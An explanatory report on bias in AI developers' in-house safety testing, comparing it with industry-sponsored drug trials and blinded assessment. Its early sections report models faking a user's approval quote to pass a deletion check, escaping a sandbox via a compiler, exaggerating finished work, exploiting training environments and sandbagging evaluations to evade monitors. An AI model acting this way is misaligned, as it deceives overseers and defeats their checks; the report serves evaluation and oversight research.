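# Can AI developers' own staff be trusted to test their systems?

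## What do staff testers do, and how could their evidence be biased?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and most of the testers are company employees. They look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying about unfinished work or reaching files outside a sandbox (the closed environment in which a model runs during a test). The developer publishes the results in a system card for each new model and in periodic risk reports on all its models, in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

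Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the tests in-house. The two are a single model, released in September under stricter and looser safeguards. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had run all the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 itself, except those that its *System Card* (2026) for that model credits to outsiders.

A staff tester is an employee who uses, attacks or evaluates the employer's system, and whose findings inform a judgement about its safety. Staff testers know the system well and can work with unfinished versions of it for months, but they also depend on its developer for their living.

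### Using the model, attacking it, grading it

Much of the evidence comes from staff doing their ordinary jobs. Software companies call using their own product in daily work "dogfooding", and Anthropic relies on it for one of its most important safety judgements, whether a model has reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the pace of progress. Anthropic calls its staff's day-to-day use of Mythos 5.1 before release "the most significant factor" in deciding that the model could not replace them. Staff had collected cases in which the model stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was or ignored key instructions, but Anthropic chose not to quote any of these cases.

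Daily use also leaves logs, which software can search. By monitoring internal traffic, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around a restriction, in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its staff's tasks from its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

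Anthropic's risk reports also draw on dogfooding. Its February 2026 report listed "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among the safeguards, which means relying on staff to notice if something is wrong. In one step of its argument, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from the company's own alignment assessment (its tests of whether the model pursues unintended aims) that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic also uses the same prerelease use in its marketing. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its launch announcement, cites software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

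Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to test it. For Mythos 5.1, internal and external specialists tried to develop catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model's help. They then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). For the first time, Anthropic also gave the task to its own science fellows, whose plans were judged only marginally feasible. OpenAI has handed part of this work to attacker models, which search for prompts that get past Astra's refusals. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the kinds of attacks it saw in training.

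Formal evaluations are set tasks with a score and, often, a threshold chosen in advance. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. People still have to interpret these scores. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a capabilities report, a separate internal team criticised it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision after consulting outside experts on the final results.

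Developers rely more on judgement as models become too capable for the tests. Scores below a certain level would have let Anthropic easily rule out the AI-research threshold for Opus 4.6, but the model had roughly reached that level. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the determination therefore rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of the card that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) described the general procedure: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays below the AI-research threshold.

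### In-house, contracted and independent testers

In a conference talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) placed testers on a spectrum. First-party testers are the developer's own teams, who have the deepest access and a great deal of expertise. Second-party testers are outsiders who work with the developer by contract or other arrangement. His examples are the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and OpenAI's network of recruited red-teamers. Third-party testers have the most independence and need no arrangement with the developer. They can be any user, journalist, doctor or security researcher who comes across a problem.

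Longpre argues for outside testers because company teams, which he calls phenomenal, cannot cover enough uses, not because he assumes that staff are dishonest. He says that about a billion people use these systems, in tens of languages, and that no internal team is likely to have a fluent speaker of each. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws, especially when people use a system in ways nobody considered during development. In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for standard flaw reports and legal protection for the people who file them.

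The categories blur in practice. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, with ten business days of access and three sets of tasks of its own choosing. But it based its assessment primarily on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR tentatively concluded that the model's abilities were not enough to automate AI research fully, and Anthropic cites this as consistent with its own view. It is consistent, but the two opinions share much of their evidence and should not count as two independent witnesses. (Some outside testers now get employee-like access, in what METR and others call embedded assessments.)

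### A lean, as opposed to noise or lack of skill

Bias is an error that stays in the same direction when different people repeat a test, whereas random error varies from person to person. When chemists red-teamed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it 0. With ratings that far apart, three raters are too few, and adding more would bring the average closer to the truth. But if all the raters hope for the same answer, adding more won't correct their shared bias and will make the wrong average look more certain.

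Staff can also miss flaws because they lack skill, even if they have no wish for a good result. After noticing that Mythos 5.1 had learned to guess passwords, Anthropic audited the simulated computers (environments) on which it trains its models and found that around half of them rewarded cheating or left openings for it. Staff had attacked the newer environments before using them, but with older, weaker models that could not find the holes. They had not gone back to the older environments after improving their checks. In a search for flaws, incompetence and favourable bias both lead to a clean report. Better tools help an unskilled tester, but reducing bias requires giving testers less say over the result or less knowledge of whose product they are testing.

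Bias among staff testers does not always favour release. A tester who admires a model may overrate its abilities, which errs on the side of caution when the test is whether the model has become dangerous. A colleague who wants the launch to go ahead has a motive to underrate those abilities.

### Four places where it can enter

Bias can enter a system card through what staff test, what they notice, what they count and what they report.

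Readers can't tell from test results how the tests were chosen. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit puts each model through about 4,100 sessions, in which a second model acts out a scenario and a third scores the behaviour. The scenarios come from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 descriptions, so the audit mostly explores situations that the list's writers thought to include. Anthropic acknowledges thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. Such gaps are ordinary, but they bias the evidence if they tend to fall where the product is weak.

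Testers need some suspicion to notice a model's errors. The biology red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans and readily revised them when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. An engineer who has worked happily with a model for a month may be slower to object, and may blame a strange answer on a badly worded request.

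Staff then have to turn their observations into totals. METR (2026), reviewing the February risk report, found that Anthropic's summary of its 16-person survey had counted one missing answer as negative. The error favoured the conclusion that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. One such error doesn't prove bias, but a single answer carries some weight in a sample of 16, and staff have to decide how to treat blanks, borderline cases and outliers in every test.

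Staff who write a report choose which existing results to include. As an experiment, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussion channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment section was a fair summary. The model called the draft accurate and unusually candid, with reservations that "concern selection rather than accuracy". For instance, it noted that the draft reported two further observations of worrying behaviour only in aggregate, and that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some gaps that staff knew about. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations and thought them less concerning than the incident it did describe. The reviewer was itself one of Anthropic's products. Outside readers also cannot check many of Anthropic's measures of how much AI is speeding up its research,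 because the company redacted them from its public risk report as sensitive.

### Why a clean report is weaker evidence than a flaw

Bias does much less harm to findings that others can check. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to retrieve files from outside its sandbox. The partner searched further, found that the previous model had done the same thing on the same test, and closed the hole. The record of the run would have been equally good evidence if an Anthropic employee had made the discovery, because anyone with access can check a recorded failure, whatever the finder's motives. People can still dispute how serious the failure is, and checking it requires details such as the model version and the route of access. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms do not ask for these details.

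When a tester reports finding nothing, there is no such record to check. The report's value depends on how likely the tester was to find a flaw that was there, and on how candid the tester is about what came up. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. If a model did this unprompted, even a scrupulous tester would have a low chance of finding its flaws. Many of the statements that clear a model for release are of this weaker kind, including Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its researchers, which rests on what staff have not seen.

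Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference. Let *p* be the chance of a serious flaw before testing and *s* the testers' sensitivity, and assume no false alarms. (The assumption is mild, since somebody can check a reported flaw and throw it out.) Then the chance that the flaw is there despite a clean report is

P(flaw | clean report) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

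The top of the fraction is the chance that a flaw exists and the testers miss it, and the bottom is the chance of a clean report for any reason. If 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw, testers with 90% sensitivity catch 18 and miss 2, so 82 models get a clean report and 2 of those, or about 2.4%, are flawed. With 50% sensitivity, the testers miss 10, so 10 of 90 clean reports are wrong, or about 11%. With zero sensitivity, the chance stays at 20%, so a clean report gives no information about whether a model is flawed.

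The same formula should account for candour, because readers learn of a flaw only if somebody tests for it, notices it, counts it and reports it. If each of these four stages does reasonably well, passing on 90% of the flaws that reach it, about 66% of flaws (0.9⁴) are reported. The chance that a flaw exists when none is reported is then 7.9%, more than three times the 2.4% that a single 90% stage would give.

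Adding testers helps only if their misses are independent. Ten testers who each catch half of all flaws will together catch 99.9% if their misses are independent, but may still catch only half if they share a blind spot. A run of clean reports is not enough to tell which is the case, because good testers checking a sound model and poor testers checking a flawed one can both produce it. To measure the share of flaws that testers catch, someone has to test them on known flaws, for example by planting some.

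### The vocabulary of clinical trials

Drug research has standard names for roles that also exist in AI testing. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for a trial, often the drug's maker; in AI testing it is the developer. The investigator conducts the trial, as a red-teamer or evaluation engineer conducts a test. The assessor judges the outcome, such as whether a patient improved or an answer was harmful. Blinding keeps assessors, investigators or patients from knowing who received which treatment. AI graders may need blinding too, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Allegiance is a researcher's prior belief in, or attachment to, the treatment under test, whether or not money is involved. An employee of an AI company can be both investigator and assessor, believe in the product, and own shares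 in the company.

Medicine is the natural comparison because its researchers have spent decades measuring how these roles affect results. They can compare trials that a manufacturer funded with trials of similar drugs that it did not fund, and they can have blinded and unblinded assessors score the same patients. AI testing is too young to have a comparable body of paired results. The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial usually estimates an average effect over many patients, whereas much safety testing is meant to find rare failures, and one confirmed failure can matter more than a thousand uneventful runs.

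## How much better do results look when the maker runs or pays for the test?

When a manufacturer sponsors a medical study, the outcome favours its product roughly 30% more often than when somebody else pays, according to *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. (Cochrane is an international network of researchers that pools the findings of medical studies.) The review covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. The philosopher Sismondo reports in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

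The reviewers calculated a risk ratio by dividing the share of sponsored studies with favourable outcomes by the share of other studies with favourable outcomes. For results on how well the product works, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. For the researchers' overall conclusions, it was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. Most of those 64 would have been favourable without the sponsorship, but a reader can't tell which 14 would not have been.

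Careless methods don't explain the gap. Cochrane's reviewers checked for the usual flaws in trials, such as predictable assignment of patients to treatments, patients dropping out and unreported outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they had satisfactory blinding more often. The one warning sign was that their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checklists miss. System cards also describe their methods at length, but judging by the drug evidence, a careful methods section is a poor guide to whether the results are biased.

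The finding closest to safety testing is also the least certain. Sponsored studies gave a reassuring picture of harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but that estimate comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore give a reassuring picture almost three times as often as other studies, or a third less often.

Sismondo argues that companies and their subcontractors design, organise, analyse and write up most of the trials they sponsor, even when the named authors are academics. About 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than independent researchers. The Cochrane comparison is therefore largely between trials the maker controls and trials it doesn't, which makes it closer to in-house AI testing than a comparison of funding alone would be.

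### Comparing like with like

The 2017 review is still the standard reference. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites the review's ratio of 1.34. More recent studies have reported both more and less worrying figures.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Companies were the only funders of 303 trials, and 279 of those (92%) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor. Of the 106 trials that companies funded jointly with others, 85 (80%) did. Company analysts took part in 280 of the 600 trials and were the only analysts in 125. Of the 92 industry-funded trials that did not randomly assign patients to treatments, 90 favoured the sponsor.

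A success rate of 92% means little without the rate for comparable independent trials, which Siena and colleagues did not measure. Doctors tend to cite trials of treatments that work, so the most-cited trials will include many successes regardless of who paid for them. The gap between 92% and 80% is more informative, although trials with mixed funding may also be designed to answer different questions. The researchers write that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

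Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, compared commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis, which pools trials that ask much the same question. They combined eight earlier studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. Their ratio of odds ratios, which falls below 1 when commercially funded trials show a larger benefit than the others, was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06. They therefore found no clear effect of commercial funding overall.

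They had also planned to split the eight studies into two groups. In the studies that only recorded who paid for each trial, the ratio was 1.06, again with no clear effect. In those that judged the risk that the funder influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which means that trials at high risk exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. If this holds up, the bias comes mainly from the funder's control over the trial rather than from the funding itself. That would be bad news for in-house AI testing, where the developer controls everything. But the evidence is a single subgroup difference, which Nejstgaard and colleagues say needs confirmation.

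A larger project called COMFIT may supply it. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* describes a database of 4,936 trials in 554 meta-analyses. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding, whether or not the funder had much influence. This is not the project's main analysis, and the result does not fit well with the 1.06.

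An exaggeration of around 10% can coexist with a 27% surplus of favourable results, because a trial usually counts as favourable when it crosses a threshold, such as statistical significance, and a small exaggeration is enough to move a trial that is already close. The like-for-like method compares trials that ask similar questions, so it misses any advantage a company gains by choosing the question. AI models are also judged against thresholds. Mythos 5.1 was only just over the threshold on one of Anthropic's virology tests, and a bias of a few per cent would have put it on the other side.

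The gap also varies a lot between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 studies of surgical research, five of which found a significant link with sponsorship. One orthopaedic study found positive outcomes in 86% of industry-funded work and 24% of independent work. A study of ear, nose and throat surgery found the reverse, 35% and 51%, though that difference could be chance. Most of the 11 sampled only a handful of prominent journals. For heart drugs and devices, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, which is almost no difference, but only 12% of the trials lacked industry funding, so there was little to compare with. The pattern also appears outside medical products. Lisa Bero, one of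 the Cochrane reviewers, described research on dairy food and heart disease at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Independent studies had found almost no effect, while industry-sponsored ones had found a larger, favourable one.

### How sponsored trials come out well

Several mechanisms by which industry funding distorts results are well documented, although it is much harder to say how much each contributes. Some critics still doubt that the better results amount to bias. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism.

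A company can test its product against a weak opponent. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors rated the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses removed. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27. The results in the title form a circle, and they can't all be right, because three drugs can't each be better than the next.

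Two of the researchers then read the full reports and looked for choices that could have tilted the result. Rival manufacturers let doctors raise the dose of risperidone to 10 or even 12 mg a day. Studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg and found that higher doses caused more side effects with no added benefit. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out 20 mg, the most effective dose. Some required one drug's dose to be raised slowly but not the other's, which gave the first drug less time to work in a short trial. Most of these choices can reasonably be defended, and the package insert often allowed the dose. Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of them changed a result.

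Some sponsors won because they had the better drug. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone better than quetiapine. Sponsored trials that favored olanzapine over risperidone, or risperidone over quetiapine, were therefore right, but those that favored quetiapine over olanzapine still need explaining.

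Companies often avoid comparing their product with a rival's. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. AI developers do something similar when they compare a new model with their previous one, as OpenAI did in its count of Astra's flags for misbehaviour. This is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show whether Astra behaves better than a competitor's model, or well enough. In an adversarial test, the equivalent of a weak comparison is a weak attacker, such as the older models that Anthropic's staff used to check its training environments.

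A company can also run fair trials and publish only those with results it likes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews, which include unpublished trials, for 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. According to American Medical News (2008), 94% of the trials in the published literature appeared positive, but only 51% did in the FDA's analysis of published and unpublished data together. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the same data, gives the total as 74 trials, 23 of them unpublished. All 12 drugs looked less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by as much as 41% for nefazodone.

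Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in their update under the same title, examined 30 trials of newer antidepressants and found that transparent publication was more common than for the older drugs. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with conclusions that matched the FDA's, but only seven of the 15 negative ones did. Readers of a system card have no public equivalent of the FDA's files, so they cannot count the internal tests that a developer ran and left out.

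Missing trials explain only part of the difference between 94% and 51%. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful, while 48 of the 51 trials with published results (94%) were presented as successes. So even if all 38 were published as successes, journals presented at least ten other trials as successes when the FDA did not consider them successful. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, describes companies' negative trials as either unpublished or distorted to look positive.

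Researchers can make a trial look better by measuring many outcomes and emphasizing those that came out well. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing on each of ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of passing on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, where internal company documents let researchers compare what the company had planned with what it published. However, selective reporting of outcomes may be a problem in research generally, since Cochrane's reviewers found it no more common in sponsored studies than in others.

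### The same drug under different sponsors

Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, looked for every such case among antidepressants and antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor assessors knew who was getting which treatment. She compared how each drug did against the same alternative in trials with and without its manufacturer's involvement.

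Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. On average, a drug was 0.35 standard deviations ahead of the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, and sponsorship added 0.17. In sponsored trials of paroxetine against a placebo, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on the placebo. In unsponsored trials, the shares were 25% and 23%. The effect was smaller (39%) when Oostrom compared company trials with government and academic ones, and larger (83%) when she compared trials by different companies. This would be expected if each company's trials favoured its own drug and the government and academic trials favoured none.

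She then tried to find out where the extra effectiveness came from. She had data on 77 unpublished trials. A good result raised the chance of publication much more for drugs whose makers had a stake in the trial than for other drugs. Including the unpublished trials cut the sponsor effect by 20%. But many more trials must have been missing, because only 23%, or about one in four, of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in her data. If there were four unpublished trials for each one she found, the sponsor effect would fall by about half. If her whole sample were only a quarter of all trials, and all the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she found, it would fall by about 90%.

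Publication explains between half and nine tenths of the gap, on assumptions that Oostrom calls strong. She estimates that trial design explains 4%, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design may have contributed nothing or almost half. She could only test features that the reports recorded, such as dose, trial length and patients' ages. The sponsor effect shrank after journals began to require advance registration, which is consistent with publication being the main cause, but other rules and habits changed in the same years.

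If the 90% figure is about right, most of the people who ran these trials produced honest results, and the bias entered later, when someone chose which results to release. For an AI company, that would shift suspicion from the engineer who runs an evaluation to whoever decides what goes into the system card.

Researchers paid by a product's maker may be less likely to report its flaws. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) gives a disturbing example. Cancer patients with anaemia often received drugs that act like erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and laboratory scientists wanted to know whether these drugs might also help tumours grow. Of 34 studies by scientists without industry funding, 32 found that erythropoietin set off signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the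 manufacturers funded or employed reported such signals. Of 42 independent studies that looked for changes in how the cells behaved, 24 found them, while none of the seven company-paid researchers did.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the seven had been as likely to find the changes as the independent scientists (57%), the probability that none of them would do so was about 0.3%. They may have used different cells or doses, or they may have found the changes and not reported them. Fugh-Berman notes that the effect on tumours in patients was still unknown when she wrote, so the independent scientists were not necessarily right about the danger. But the results are what one would expect from testers with very low sensitivity, and a company that relied on its own researchers would have had no reports of the changes.

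### Developers who test their own software

AI staff who test their own systems are like doctors and engineers who build a computer system and then test it themselves. Drug trials are less similar, because the drug is finished before they begin and the people who run them seldom invented it. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (2005), by Amit Garg and colleagues, reviewed trials of software that advises doctors, for instance by reminding them of an overdue test or warning about a dose. The software improved doctors' performance far more often in trials by people who had also developed it than in trials by other people.

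Pavel Roshanov and colleagues returned to the question in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), using more trials, all of them randomised. Their statistical model adjusted for differences between the systems, such as whether doctors had to give a reason for overriding the advice. Systems were still more likely to succeed when their developers tested them. The model could adjust only for features described in the trial reports, so the systems tested by their developers could have been better in ways the reports didn't mention.

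Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the same model on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). It separated patients with sepsis from the rest much less well than Epic had reported. It missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised so many alerts that staff would have struggled to act on them. Hospitals differ in their patients and researchers differ in how they define sepsis, so the results might have been worse at Michigan even if Epic had tested the model scrupulously, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures when buying it would still have been misled.

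Education research has the same problem. *Do Developer-Commissioned Evaluations Inflate Effect Sizes?* (2020), by Rebecca Wolf and colleagues, found that teaching programmes showed substantially larger average effects when their developers had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. The studies came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection that includes only studies meeting its quality standards, so poor design is an unlikely cause, as it was in the Cochrane review.

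### Could the explanation be innocent?

Companies have good reason to fund products that already look promising. A company that drops its failures early will see more successes in its late trials than a university department that tests whatever interests it. Oostrom found that companies fund more effective drugs than governments and academics do, and that they also compare them with weaker competitors. Choosing better products can explain part of the Cochrane gap and probably much of the 92% among the most-cited trials. It can't explain the difference that remained when she held the drug and its competitor constant, or the pairs of antipsychotics whose ranking reversed when the sponsor changed. It also can't explain why the antidepressant trials looked better in journals than in the FDA's files, because both reported the same trials.

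In a subtler version of this argument, drugs that reach the market may have had some luck in their first trials, which companies run. Later, more independent trials would then show weaker results even without bias. When Oostrom kept only the trials that followed a drug's approval, the sponsor effect fell by just 15%.

Industry trials are also often better run. Among the most-cited trials, Siena and colleagues could find a full protocol for 92% of those with only industry funding and for 72% of the rest. (Raw data were available for only one of the 303 industry trials, compared with 15 of the other 297.) A large, well-managed trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so competence alone could produce more statistically significant results. Competence explains larger benefits much less well. When Oostrom adjusted for the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, the dropout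 rate and the kind of patients enrolled, the sponsor effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.16 standard deviations. Competence also can't explain conclusions that go further than the results, and better blinding should make a sponsor's product look worse, if it has any effect.

For software and teaching programmes, the best innocent explanation for developers' better results is that they implement their own product more faithfully. The criminologist Manuel Eisner opened a debate about this in *No effects in independent prevention trials* (2009). Programmes to prevent crime and violence tend to do well when their developers test them, but later independent trials often find little or no effect. On what Eisner called the cynical view, the developers' interests bias their decisions about design, analysis and reporting. On the high-fidelity view, the developers' results are real because they train staff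 properly, notice when a session goes wrong and deliver the programme as intended, while outsiders test a weaker version.

Fidelity explains very little of the difference in results for drugs, since a capsule of Effexor contains the same molecule whoever hands it out. It could explain a lot of the difference for decision software, because developers can fit the software to their own clinic, show colleagues how to use it and repair it when it breaks. Garg's and Roshanov's results are compatible with either view. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to record how well each team delivered the product, and then check whether outsiders who deliver it equally well get the developers' results. If they don't, that would count against the high-fidelity view.

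AI developers' staff probably use their models with unusual skill. An engineer who has spent months with a model knows how to phrase a request and when to distrust an answer, and so will run into fewer problems than a new customer. In tests of dangerous abilities, this skill makes the result err on the side of caution, because an expert can get more out of the model than most attackers could. But where skill prevents problems, a truthful report of the staff's experience will make the model look safer than it will be for the public. An independent tester with the same skill would get the same flattering result, so the company would also need testers who are no more skilled than its customers.

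## What changes when the person judging the result knows what is being tested?

The effect of what an assessor knows is easier to isolate than the effect of a maker's influence, which is hard to separate from all the other ways company trials differ from academic ones. Two people can judge the same patient, one knowing the treatment and the other not. A Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis did this with every patient at every assessment. Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (2001, first published 1994) compared the two sets of judgements in *The impact of blinding on the results of a … multiple sclerosis clinical trial*.

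Some patients received intravenous cyclophosphamide and prednisone, a steroid. Others took both drugs and had weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. A control group received placebo medicines and a sham plasma exchange. The blinded neurologists found that neither treatment did better than the placebo, but the unblinded neurologists found that the plasma exchange patients were doing statistically significantly better at 6, 12 and 24 months. Patients who had correctly guessed their treatment did no better than those who hadn't, which suggests that the difference arose in the neurologists' judgement. Without the blinded neurologists, the researchers would have concluded that the treatment worked when it probably didn't.

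People often cite the trial to argue for blinding, but its evidence is weak. The unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from only one of the two treatments, and not at every assessment. In a later reanalysis, changing the verdict on two of 140 patients removed the difference.

### Two assessors, the same patients

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) looked for every trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They reanalysed the 21 trials with usable data, which included 4,391 patients.

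This design is strong because both assessors work within one trial, so nearly everything except the assessor's knowledge stays the same. Separate blinded and unblinded trials may also differ in their patients, doses and general quality. Some differences can remain even within one trial. For example, a nurse may examine the wound itself while a blinded surgeon sees only a photograph, or the two may see the patient on different days. Each of the 21 trials had at least one such complication, though the results did not clearly depend on them.

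For each trial, Hróbjartsson's team calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure from the unblinded assessor's verdicts and divided it by the odds ratio from the blinded assessor's verdicts. The average result was 0.64 (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average, or by 22% when measured as a ratio of risks instead of odds. Results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and the researchers advise against using the average to correct any particular trial.

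Very few verdicts had to change to produce this bias. Suppose a treatment fails in 20 of 100 patients and a placebo fails in 30 of 100. The odds of failure are 20 to 80 with the treatment and 30 to 70 with the placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.58. If an optimistic assessor counts six of the treatment failures as successes, the odds ratio drops by 35%, to 0.38, although the verdict has changed for only 3% of the 200 patients. In the real trials, the median share of patients whose verdicts would have had to change to cancel the bias was also 3%. The two assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, so most of their disagreements must have offset one another.

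The unblinded assessors were more optimistic than the blinded assessors about both groups, especially the patients on the new treatment. They counted 35% fewer failures among those patients and 18% fewer among controls.

The group's 2013 review covered outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. Unblinded assessors added 0.23 standard deviations to the apparent benefit, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.40, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. Blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34, so unblinded assessors exaggerated it by about 68%. The added 0.23 is somewhat larger than the 0.17 that Oostrom attributed to sponsorship. The trials she studied were all double-blind, so bias from unblinded assessors could add to the sponsor effect.

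In trials that measured how long it took until something happened, such as a fracture healing or a disease getting worse, the direction of the bias depended on which treatments were compared. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of new treatments by an average of 27% (7% to 43%) in seven trials that compared them with a placebo, no treatment or a standard treatment. In four other trials, which compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form, unblinded assessors favoured the old form by about as much (ratio 1.33, interval 0.98 to 1.82). Presumably they expected the intravenous form to work better. If so, unblinded assessors favour whichever treatment they expect to work, which is usually but not always the new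 one.

### Blinded trials against unblinded ones

A much larger study found almost no effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), part of the MetaBLIND project, covered 142 meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, 1,153 trials in all. It compared trials on the same medical question. For assessors, it used 397 trials with subjective outcomes and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement and 1.10 for those that needed most, with wide intervals around both, so it did not fall as outcomes became more subjective.

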